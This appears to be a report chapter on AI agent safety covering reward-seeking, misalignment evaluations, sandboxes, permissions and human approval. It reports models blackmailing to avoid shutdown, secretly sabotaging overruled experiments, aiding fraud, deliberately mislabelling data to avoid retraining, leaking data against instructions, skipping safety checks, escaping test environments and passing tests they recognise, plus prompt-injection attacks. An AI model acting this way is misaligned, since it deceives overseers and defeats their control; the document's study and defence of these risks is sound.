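Varied training environments can favor reward-seeking over narrower tricks. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 attempts, split evenly across environments. A trick that works in only one environment is useful in 10,000 attempts if there are 10 environments, but in only 100 if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in all 100,000 attempts either way. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, also implies that with enough variety, reward-seeking can dominate even if it starts out very rare.

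This is the best argument for an inherent link between capability and bad behaviour, because developers also use varied training to make models more generally able. But honestly attempting the task is also a general strategy. If every grader were accurate, an honest model and a reward-seeking one would score the same, so training would not favour the reward-seeking one. Faulty graders do favour reward-seeking, but developers can repair them.

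### Training that reduced blackmail

Training has also improved models' behaviour. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic published in 2025, an AI agent learns that people plan to shut it down and has the chance to blackmail an engineer. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated what had gone wrong in *Teaching Claude Why*. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools. When the model acted as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on expectations from its original training text, which includes many stories about AI behaving badly. One sign of this was that Claude Sonnet 4, another Claude 4 model, misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

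The team then trained Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured its average rate of misbehavior across scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
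| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The advice looked least like the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. But training on it matched the best result with a small fraction of the text, and produced the best-behaved model on a broader audit. Training on scenarios similar to the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on other measures. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect.

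Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, so their scores are weak evidence of how they behave in other situations. Despite this training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar settings. The results for later models are better evidence, because Anthropic did not train them on such scenarios.

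Developers may also be able to let a model learn from a flawed task without learning to cheat. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, using a technique like the one for hazardous knowledge. When a monitor detected cheating, they confined what the model learned from it to one part of the model, which they later deleted. This could prevent even kinds of cheating that the monitor had missed, and the models still learned the intended task. So far, they have shown this only in small models with simple monitors.

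### Failures that remained in summer 2026

A year after designing the blackmail test, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six developers in simulated jobs to look for new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* reports four kinds: secretly changing code, helping with fraud, mislabelling data, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

In the sabotage scenario, an AI research agent has objected to an experiment and its team has overruled it. In the fraud scenario, the founder of a failing company asks the agent to tidy up records that show a suspicious payment to himself. The table gives results out of 20 runs for some of the models.

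| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Hid the interference | Altered records that could reveal fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 11 | 6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

The results did not consistently improve or worsen with capability. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5 on both tests, but Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.6 on both. Grok 4.3 interfered with the experiment less than most of the other models but altered the fraud records more than any of them.

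GPT-5.5 also failed in opposite ways. In some runs, it helped the founder deceive investors. In another, it recognised the fraud, leaked information from his laptop to a lawyer and warned the investors after he had told it to stop. Refusing to continue would have been safer because the model's actions were irreversible and it could have been wrong about him, though a user might sympathise with its choice.

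The mislabelling experiment casts more doubt on Anthropic's judgment of Mythos Preview. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the other AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls when told that the correct label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, and in 16.7% when told that the opposite label would be used that way.

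Models from other developers mislabelled at most 14.4% of the calls that carried the warning, but the comparison is not fair because the transcripts concerned causes that Claude models tend to care about, such as opposing mass surveillance. Clearer instructions with a stricter definition of compliance sharply reduced Mythos Preview's mislabelling, to 6.7%, though in most of the remaining calls it gave no valid label, usually because it refused. An operator can handle an open refusal, but a false label introduces errors into whatever depends on it. This matters for restriction because developers increasingly use one model to monitor another.

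### What a simulated scenario can show

Simulations are good at showing that a behaviour is possible, and they can reveal its causes if the experimenters change one thing at a time. The labelling experiment did this well, changing only the stated consequence while keeping the transcripts and correct labels the same.

These experiments are much worse at showing how often a behaviour would occur in real use. Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for failures and adjusted their scenarios against particular models, so a low rate for another model may mean only that they did not find the version of the scenario that would make it misbehave. Twenty runs is also a small sample, since a model that never misbehaves in 20 independent runs could still have a true rate of up to about 14%.

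Another problem is that models may recognize that they are being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that its situation might be a test in 12 of the 20 sabotage runs. It hid its sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is no clear difference, though the sample is too small to rule one out. Højmark and colleagues found a more awkward case, in which a model sided with users against the grader's stated preference because it had worked out that the real graders would reward this.

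Greater capability makes the problem worse, because a reward-seeker that understands its graders can pass the tests meant to expose it. Suppose that one in ten candidate models is a reward-seeker and that honest models pass an alignment test 99% of the time. If reward-seekers pass 30% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is a reward-seeker from 10% to about 3%. If they pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 9.6%. A high score from a very capable model is therefore weaker evidence of alignment than the same score from a model that could not have recognised the test. Anthropic's replays of the 2026 incidents had the same weakness, because its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated.

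### Whether capability and trust have to trade off

Capability and good behaviour do not necessarily trade off, since developers have made the same model behave much better or much worse through training that had little to do with its general ability. The training method matters more than capability. Large-scale reinforcement learning creates many chances to reward cheating by accident, and avoiding them requires checks that slow development.

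Capability is more firmly linked to how much damage a model can do. A model that is good at security work can do more harm than one that is not, even if it rarely tries. It can also work alone for longer, which gives a failure more time to grow. But much of the damage depends on what the model can access, which operators control. If a new model misbehaves a quarter as often as the old one, an operator can give it four times as much access and face about the same expected harm from misbehaviour. If the new model has only learned to recognise the tests and still misbehaves as often as the old one, the same decision quadruples the expected harm.

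## Sandboxes and narrow permissions: how they work and what they cost

CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes sandboxes, which limit the resources an agent can reach, from permissions, which limit what it may do with those resources. Neither depends on the model behaving well, but both also prevent some useful work.

### What happens when a contained agent acts

Suppose the online shop's coding agent runs in a sandbox on a developer's laptop and needs to read a file. The model writes a request, and the harness checks it against its rules, such as which tools require approval. If the request passes, the harness starts a small program inside the sandbox to read the file. The program can reach the disk only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which compares the file's location with the sandbox's policy and either returns the contents or denies access.

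Running code is harder to check because the harness can inspect only the command that starts it. A command that runs the shop's tests may launch dozens of other programs, and nobody could tell from the command what they will all do. A well-built sandbox applies the same policy to every program that starts inside it. The kernel checks each file these programs try to open, so it can block a harmful effect that a reviewer would not have predicted.

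An agent needs a network connection to contact a server, and many sandboxes block these connections by default. Any connections the operator permits usually go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards messages. The proxy controls outbound traffic, which is called egress control. It checks each requested address against an allowlist of permitted destinations and drops requests to any others.

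These checks only cover requests that pass through them. In Claude Cowork, local connectors link Claude to other software on the user's computer. Anthropic runs them outside the sandbox, partly because some need to work with local databases. The company treats them like any other program a user might install and lets administrators decide which to allow.

### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

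A process sandbox restricts programs running on an ordinary operating system. A container also gives programs their own view of files and other running programs, but it shares the kernel of the host, the machine it runs on. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor keeps it separate from the host. Intermediate designs include gVisor, which puts an extra kernel-like layer between a container and the host, and microVMs, which are virtual machines with most of the simulated hardware removed.

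| Boundary | What code must defeat to get out | Delay | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The policy or the host's kernel | Very little | Works with the user's own files and tools |
| Container | The host's kernel | Short start-up | Clean environment, separate from the user's tools |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor, then the host | Short start-up, some slower operations | Some software will not run |
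| Virtual machine | The hypervisor or a connection to the host | Starts a whole operating system | Runs most software, but the operator must connect outside files and tools |

The main weakness of a plain container is that it shares the host's kernel, so one serious kernel flaw can expose everything on the host. Microsoft chose microVMs for this reason when it redesigned an agent that runs its own code. However, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites testing which found that an ordinary virtual machine is not enough to contain the most cyber-capable models.

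A stronger boundary can make a sandbox slower, but this rarely matters as much as whether the agent can still reach the files and programs it needs. The sandbox starts once, and the agent may then work for hours.

### Three products, three boundaries

Anthropic has built a different boundary for each of its main agent products, depending on where the agent runs and how well its users can supervise it.

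| Product | Boundary | What the agent's code can damage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Files from that session | No access to the user's own files |
| Claude Code | Process sandbox on the user's machine | The project folder | The user must judge exceptions |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's machine | The folder the user selects | Slower start and more that can break |

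Claude.ai runs code in a container that lasts for one session, so the code never touches the user's computer. Anthropic mainly had to protect its own servers, and its customers from one another. This is safe for the user, but it can't support an agent that needs to work on a large project for a week.

Claude Code needs access to the user's files to be useful. When users grew tired of approving its actions, Anthropic added a process sandbox that lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder but blocks network access. Requests for approval fell by 84%, so the agent could do more on its own.

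Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic did not expect them to judge whether a technical command was safe, so it chose a virtual machine whose limits apply whatever the user clicks. The machine can access a folder the user selects, and the user can make it read-only or let the agent change files but not delete them. Anthropic originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so the product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. It later moved the agent's main loop outside and kept code execution inside, so that Claude could still answer and help with the fault. Anthropic judged that this change had little effect on security.

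### How these boundaries failed

The newer parts that Anthropic wrote itself failed first. Its hypervisors, gVisor and the kernel's filters had survived years of attacks before AI agents existed, and they held up. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the answer. Anthropic also wrote the proxy that let files leave Cowork. Mature products can fail too. CoSAI attributes the escape of OpenAI models from a test environment in July 2026 to unknown flaws in another company's software.

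The Cowork leak also changed how Anthropic thinks about allowlists. The company had treated each entry as permission to contact an address, but it now treats each as permission to do anything the agent can do there. If the shop allows its agent to contact a code-hosting site to download a library, for example, the agent may also be able to publish the shop's private code there. The operator has to either limit what the agent can do at each allowed address or accept every action possible there.

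Isolation can also hide an agent's activity from a company's security staff. Many companies run security software that monitors programs on employees' computers, but it can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that these are no substitute for live monitoring. Isolating an agent could therefore reduce the damage it can do, but make the company slower to notice any damage that occurs.

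### When the model's judgment fails 24 times in 25

In an internal security test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that contained a harmful instruction. Anthropic tried the prompt 25 times, and Claude carried out the instruction 24 times.

Anthropic's safeguards rely partly on comparing what the agent does with what the user wants. Here the instruction came from the user and looked like routine work, so the safeguards had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed it too. A more careful model might have refused, but the test shows that the operator can't rely much on the model's judgment when the model has no way to know that the user has been deceived.

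In the formula from the start of the report, p was close to 1, so only a lower D could have helped. Limits on the files the agent could read and the addresses it could contact would have stopped the harm however the request was worded. This works only if the operator sets the right limits. If the task had needed the same files and address, the sandbox would have had to allow the action.

A fixed limit is also more reliable against repeated attacks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. On one benchmark of such attacks, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, but attackers who could adapt succeeded 5–6% of the time within 100 attempts. A proxy that blocks an unlisted address will block it on every attempt, unless the attacker finds a flaw in the proxy.

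### Keeping credentials outside

A sandboxed agent often needs to log in to something, but any program in the sandbox may be able to read a password stored there. Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside and gives the virtual machine a limited token for one session. Anthropic can cancel that token without affecting the user's own account.

Microsoft went further with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes four early failures that involved no attacker. When its login expired during a test, the agent obtained another instead of stopping. It sent a test image to a public website to have the text read, and it copied a customer's secret into its own memory with a note never to use it. It also shut down a virtual machine after completing only three of the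 five required safety checks.

The agent's control software, credentials and generated code were originally on the same machine. Microsoft has since moved the generated code and tools into a microVM, where they receive placeholders instead of real credentials. When a tool contacts a service, a proxy outside the microVM checks the request and substitutes a real, short-lived credential. Each placeholder works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation, so a stolen copy can't be reused.

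This does not protect secrets in the data, such as a password in a log file. Mehta and Agarwal are testing a filter that would remove them before the model reads the text. They also describe gaps Microsoft recently closed, including an action the agent could not take through one tool but could take through another.

The redesign's protection also depends on how customers configure it. Mehta and Agarwal describe outgoing connections as denied by default, but Microsoft's guide to the product's network settings lists an unrestricted mode as the default. Microsoft recommends that mode only for short-lived development or testing without sensitive data. A company that wants the tighter limits should check this setting before giving the agent access to anything important.

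### Least privilege for an agent

Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program, because nobody knows in advance exactly what the agent's task will require. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the rule has to apply at several levels. In the hypothetical examples below, the shop uses a second agent for refunds.

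| Level | Limit for the shop's refund agent |
|---|---|
| Tools | It can look up orders and issue refunds, but not change prices |
| Step | It can issue a refund only after it has found the order |
| Arguments | It can refund only the amount paid, to the original card |
| Data | It sees the last four digits of the card |
| Sub-agents | An agent that it asks to write an apology cannot issue refunds |

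Permissions in use today are usually much broader than necessary. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a test of 11 AI agents across 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool over a sufficient, more limited one more than 30% of the time. An operator therefore can't expect the agent to restrict itself.

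Surapani and colleagues use the term "intent-permission gap" for the difference between what a user wants and what the system permits. For example, Microsoft's agent had permission to shut down the virtual machine and did so under conditions in which nobody wanted it to. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains the gap with a bank transfer. If a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, a bank today can typically give the agent permission to make transfers, but that permission does not specify the amount or the recipient.

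More detailed advance permissions would not solve this, because some details emerge only during the task. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay someone a quarter of a bank balance. Under the system Sharma and colleagues propose, each service uses the request to determine which calls to expect. If the bank reports a balance of $400 in a signed message, the agent can pay $100, but paying $101 or paying anyone else would require the user's approval.

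The researchers tested the system on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing an amount. It stopped all 634 calls and asked the user about them. With the tasks as originally worded, 71 ran without interruption and 29 needed the user's approval because the request left something out. After the researchers added the missing details, all 100 ran without interruption. The result is encouraging, but most of the tasks were clear, and the system depends on a language model translating each one correctly. It also assumes that users read the task before submitting it, so it would not help someone whom an attacker had tricked into asking for the wrong thing.

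### Permissions that become dangerous together

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read confidential documents and send email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes recording what an agent does in a session and refusing certain combinations of actions. The full set of rules blocked all 544 data thefts in a benchmark, all of which succeeded without the rules. When one forbidden combination was left out, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded, so this protection depends heavily on someone identifying every dangerous combination beforehand.

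When one agent hands work to another, Muruaga gives the second agent only the permissions that both the first agent and the second agent's own role have:

sub-agent's permissions = parent's permissions ∩ role's permissions

A sub-agent gets only the permissions that both its parent agent and its role have. If a shop's main agent can read orders, issue refunds and send email, and the email-writer role allows sending email and reading the address book, a sub-agent in that role can only send email. Applying this rule at every handover, along with shared limits on total damage, ensures that the damage the agents could do never grows as work passes down the chain.

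Agents can still influence one another through the text they exchange. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of five agents to pay a company's suppliers. The team as a whole could read outside email, see private records and make changes, but no single agent could do all three. In 7 of 40 runs, a malicious email led the team to change a supplier's bank details. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read the email with a simple program that extracted a few fields, such as the invoice number and the total, and the team did not change any details in 40 further runs. This solution suits invoices, but it would not work for an agent that has to understand a customer's complaint.

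### The cost in completed tasks

Many studies of these restrictions use AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated settings such as a bank or an office. It hides an attacker's instructions in the data and measures whether the agent finishes its task and whether the attack succeeds.

Alhindi gave an agent only the functions each AgentDojo task required and enforced the limits with seL4, a small kernel whose key security properties have been proved under stated conditions. Muruaga tested session-wide rules on the same benchmark.

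A stricter design, CaMeL, uses two language models. One receives the user's request but none of the outside data, and writes a complete program for the task. The other reads the outside data but cannot use tools. An instruction hidden in an email therefore cannot add a new step to the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL to teams of agents running on five different models, and *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version on single agents.

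| Test | Restriction | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alhindi | Only the functions each task needs | 68% fell to 58% | 48% fell to 7% |
| Muruaga | Rules across a session | 8.6 points fewer with human approvals, 13.9 without | Data theft fell from 75–100% to 0% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | CaMeL for each agent | 21.6 points fewer | 12.9% fell to 0.2% |
| *SecureClaw* | Adapted CaMeL | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |

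The rows are not directly comparable. Muruaga simulated the human approvals and forced the agent to attempt each theft, which is a harder test than trying to trick it into one. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss of completed tasks on a benchmark of professional work instead of AgentDojo. Alhindi's 10-point loss was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of that size. Alhindi also used one small model and took the permissions from the benchmark's solutions. An operator who doesn't know the solution beforehand would probably grant more.

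Every attack that still succeeded in Alhindi's test used only functions the user's task required. About half of them sent money to the attacker through the payment function that the agent needed to pay a bill. Limits on function arguments, such as those of Sharma and colleagues, are meant to prevent attacks of this kind.

CaMeL's losses in completed tasks come mostly from its main protection. Its program is fully written before any data is read, so it can't add a step when a search returns something unexpected. When there was no attack, the adapted version in *SecureClaw* completed 29 of the 97 tasks, while the paper's own system, which lets the agent plan as it goes, completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports that task completion collapsed when CaMeL's security policies were on, but its own newer design achieved near-perfect security with almost no loss. The losses may therefore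 come from CaMeL's particular design rather than the general approach.

The loss also falls as models improve. For the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it was 13.4 points instead of 21.6. However, CaMeL also had fewer successful attacks to prevent on those models. Without it, attacks succeeded in 1.5% of cases against Fable 5 and in none against GPT-5.5, compared with 36.1% against the older GPT-4.1. The benchmark's attacks were fixed, so these rates may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the model.

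Narrow permissions can also make agents less useful without making them more secure. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted a least-privilege system called Progent to agents that work through a command line. Task completion fell by 64–75% relative to the unprotected agents on three of the four models with usable measurements, with no measurable gain in security. A command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so a rule about which tools an agent may use does little to separate safe actions from harmful ones. The result is specific to this adaptation. On AgentDojo, Muruaga found that Progent blocked attacks as well as the session-wide rules did, and that agents using it completed about as many tasks.

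### The cost in delay, money and human work

Checking a permission takes almost no time. In Muruaga's tests, 99% of checks took 0.24 milliseconds or less on an otherwise idle computer. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) measured the delay from a fuller set of protections for a team of six agents, including signed messages and filters on the text they exchange. Together, these protections added 225 milliseconds, or 4.7%, to a job that took 4.8 seconds.

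Extra work for the model adds much more overhead. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL reads and writes nearly three times as many tokens as an unprotected agent on a typical AgentDojo task. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, a version of CaMeL added 1.88 times the unprotected agent's tokens, while a design that consulted the planning model again at every step added 29.6 times. Sharma and colleagues' system is cheaper because it calls a model only when the user submits a task, which costs between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model and the type of task.

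Narrow permissions can also create work for people. Microsoft's operations agent can read information freely, but it needs a person's approval for every change and cannot delete anything. Mehta and Agarwal write that an agent that needs approval for every meaningful action leaves a person operating the system "one click at a time". They are building an independent check that would let low-risk changes proceed, depending on the action, its target and the evidence for it. They give no figures for how much work this would save.

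Whether a restriction is worth its cost depends on the other limits already in place. Suppose a completed task is worth $100 to the shop, and the agent completes 13.4 fewer tasks in every 100 with CaMeL, as happened with the strongest models. CaMeL then costs the shop an average of $13.40 per task. If the agent can do $1 million of damage, CaMeL breaks even if it lowers the chance of that damage by about 1 in 75,000 per task. If a sandbox has already capped the damage at $2,000, CaMeL has to lower the chance by about 1 in 150 per task. A shop therefore has much more reason to use a design as strict as CaMeL if its agent has to work on the live database, and may not need one if it can use a tight sandbox.

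## Human approval and levels of autonomy: experiments and usage data

Within the limits of a sandbox and its permissions, an agent can decide everything itself, a person can approve every action, or the two can divide the decisions.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it act without user involvement. It names each of its five levels after the role left to the user. The examples below apply the levels to the online shop.

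| Level | User's role | When the shop's code needs a repair | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The developer does the repair and asks the agent for help | High-stakes expert work, or learning a skill |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and the developer can take over the agent's part | Work the agent can do only partly |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the repair, and asks for advice | Work that depends on the user's knowledge or preferences |
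| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before consequential actions | Many small, low-stakes decisions |
| 5 | Observer | The developer can read a log and switch the agent off | Closed environments such as simulations |

Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much the model controls the program's flow. The five Knight levels depend on how people use the agent, so the same model with the same tools could be at any level. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability.

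Developers do have this choice. Claude Code can run the same model with approval required for every command or for none. But capability still affects how useful each role is, because an approver who cannot follow the agent's work cannot meaningfully approve it. Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure autonomy that blurs their own distinction between autonomy and capability. Testers would first run the agent without help, then add user involvement until it passes a benchmark, and an agent that passes alone would count as level 5. This measures how much help an agent needs, which depends on its capability, rather than how often its design makes it ask for help.

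The essay also proposes "autonomy certificates", with which an outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent operates, given its tools and setting. A developer who added a tool would have to renew the certificate. However, the level alone is a poor guide to risk. As Feng and colleagues point out, an agent that needs only one easily obtained approval to do something risky is about as dangerous as one that needs none.

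### Allowing less autonomy than a system could handle

Engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil have turned the distinction between capability and autonomy into a review procedure. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues rate each system on two five-point scales. One measures what the system can do. The other, the Allowed Autonomy Level, sets what it may do:

- A1: it performs single tasks when a person calls it.
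- A2: it gives advice, and people take all the actions.
- A3: it carries out tasks of several steps under supervision.
- A4: it pursues a goal within limits that people set beforehand.
- A5: it runs an operation under general policies, without routine supervision.

The capability rating sets the maximum autonomy level. Reviewers then choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

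Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company runs one autonomy level below the highest level they could work at. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work at A4, but a badly chosen repair can corrupt other data, so it runs at A3 and a person approves consequential actions. The second helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could act under supervision but only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well.

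In both cases, the decision depended largely on whether people could check and reverse the system's actions. That test is a better basis for a default than capability alone, and it can justify giving a system more freedom. At A3, an agent may take reversible actions without approval, such as saving a change to code under version control. The two cases show that reviewers can apply the procedure, but showing that it prevents harm would require comparing outcomes.

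### Least autonomy for groups of agents

Reviewing agents one at a time can miss the risk that they influence one another. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, extends least privilege to this case. The theory starts by measuring how far apart two actions are within an organisation:

distance = m × 2^−(2k + 1)

Here k is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0, and m is a weight from 1 to 2 that rises with sensitivity. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of 0. If m is 1.75, an action in the shop's finance department and one in customer service are 0.875 apart, while actions in two different finance teams are about 0.22 apart.

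The next step is to map influence. One agent may influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The map includes the link only if the permissions involved span at least a threshold distance, θ, which the company chooses. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach through these links. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

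1. No two actions in any agent's effective autonomy are further apart than a set limit.
2. The company has explicitly allowed every link.
3. No chain of links connects an agent that approves access with the agent that receives it, or combines reach into areas the company wants to keep separate.

Suppose one of the shop's agents requests refunds and another approves them after reading the first one's notes. If the map includes that link, the system fails the third condition, because the first agent could manipulate its approver.

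Parisel proves two main results. First, for any three resources, the distance between two of them is never greater than the larger of their distances to the third. A company can therefore divide its resources into nested zones that do not partly overlap. Second, lowering θ or adding agents to a group never removes a violation of the third condition. A lower, more cautious threshold may therefore raise more alarms, but it still raises every alarm that a higher one would.

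Neither result proves that a compliant system is safe. The theory assumes that the company has correctly mapped its resources, their sensitivity and who can approve what. It leaves out timing and assigns a distance of zero between reading a file and deleting it. Parisel illustrates the theory only with an invented company. Despite its name, the theory mainly limits combined access, so an agent could meet all three conditions and still act all day without asking anyone.

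### How people supervise coding agents

Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Claude Code's sandbox and its automatic mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions, have since reduced the number of prompts. Anthropic reports that the automatic mode stops roughly 83% of overeager actions before they run.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops) among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

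Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the start from those who gave up earlier. The most common reason for interrupting Claude was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%), so the number of interruptions doesn't measure how much harm was prevented. Developers also supervise in ways that neither number reflects. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study, found that they start overseeing the agent when they configure it and plan the work, and continue as they check the results.

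The company also examined 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. Of these, 0.8% appeared irreversible. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and this share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

These figures come from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data. The researchers analyzed each call in isolation, so they could have missed human review that came later. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, which makes the results a poor guide to agents in hospitals or banks.

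### Why a 93% approval rate does not prove inattention

To judge whether reviewers are paying attention, one has to know how many of the requests were bad. Suppose reviewers deny 700 of 10,000 requests, which gives the 93% approval rate. Suppose also that they deny 5% of the harmless requests, perhaps because they want the work done differently. If b is the share of requests that are bad, the share of bad requests they catch is

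(0.07 − 0.05 × (1 − b)) / b

The table compares two invented values of b.

| Per 10,000 requests | Assumption A: 3% are bad | Assumption B: 10% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 300 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests denied | 485 | 450 |
| Bad requests denied | 215 | 250 |
| Share of bad requests caught | 72% | 25% |

A 93% approval rate could come from fairly careful reviewers, from poor ones, or from people who deny 7% of requests at random and would catch 7% of the bad ones. If one request in 10,000 is bad, catching it rather than missing it lowers the approval rate by just 0.01 percentage points.

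A better test is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer misses, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. A reviewer who catches all 30 of 30 planted errors probably misses fewer than about one in ten errors, at 95% confidence, provided the planted errors resemble real ones. The harness must also stop planted errors from running if the reviewer approves them. The paper recommends a break, a change of task or retraining for reviewers who miss planted errors. It also recommends that people who benefit from an agent's output not be the ones who approve it.

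### What supervisors miss

Controlled studies can measure errors directly because the researchers know which requests are bad. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

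Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

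Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more facts. The benefit of organising those facts around the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, that display did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each display. All four groups probably paid more attention than people do at work, where bad requests are much rarer than one in two.

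*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its assigned task. One group decided whether to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. The third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

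| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Extra actions blocked | Extra actions approved when the person was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| A model, then the person | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The person's standing rules, then the person | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The standing rules gave the weakest protection because people set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" and then approved most of the extra actions when asked. The model referred all seven extra actions to the person, so every one that went ahead in the second group had human approval.

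Not every approval was a mistake, since some of the extra actions were arguably helpful. For example, at least 84% of people in each group approved phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Approving a request to read private messages is harder to explain as a preference, yet 35% of the first group and 74% of the people in the third group who were asked did so. People may have been more permissive because no real messages or money were at risk.

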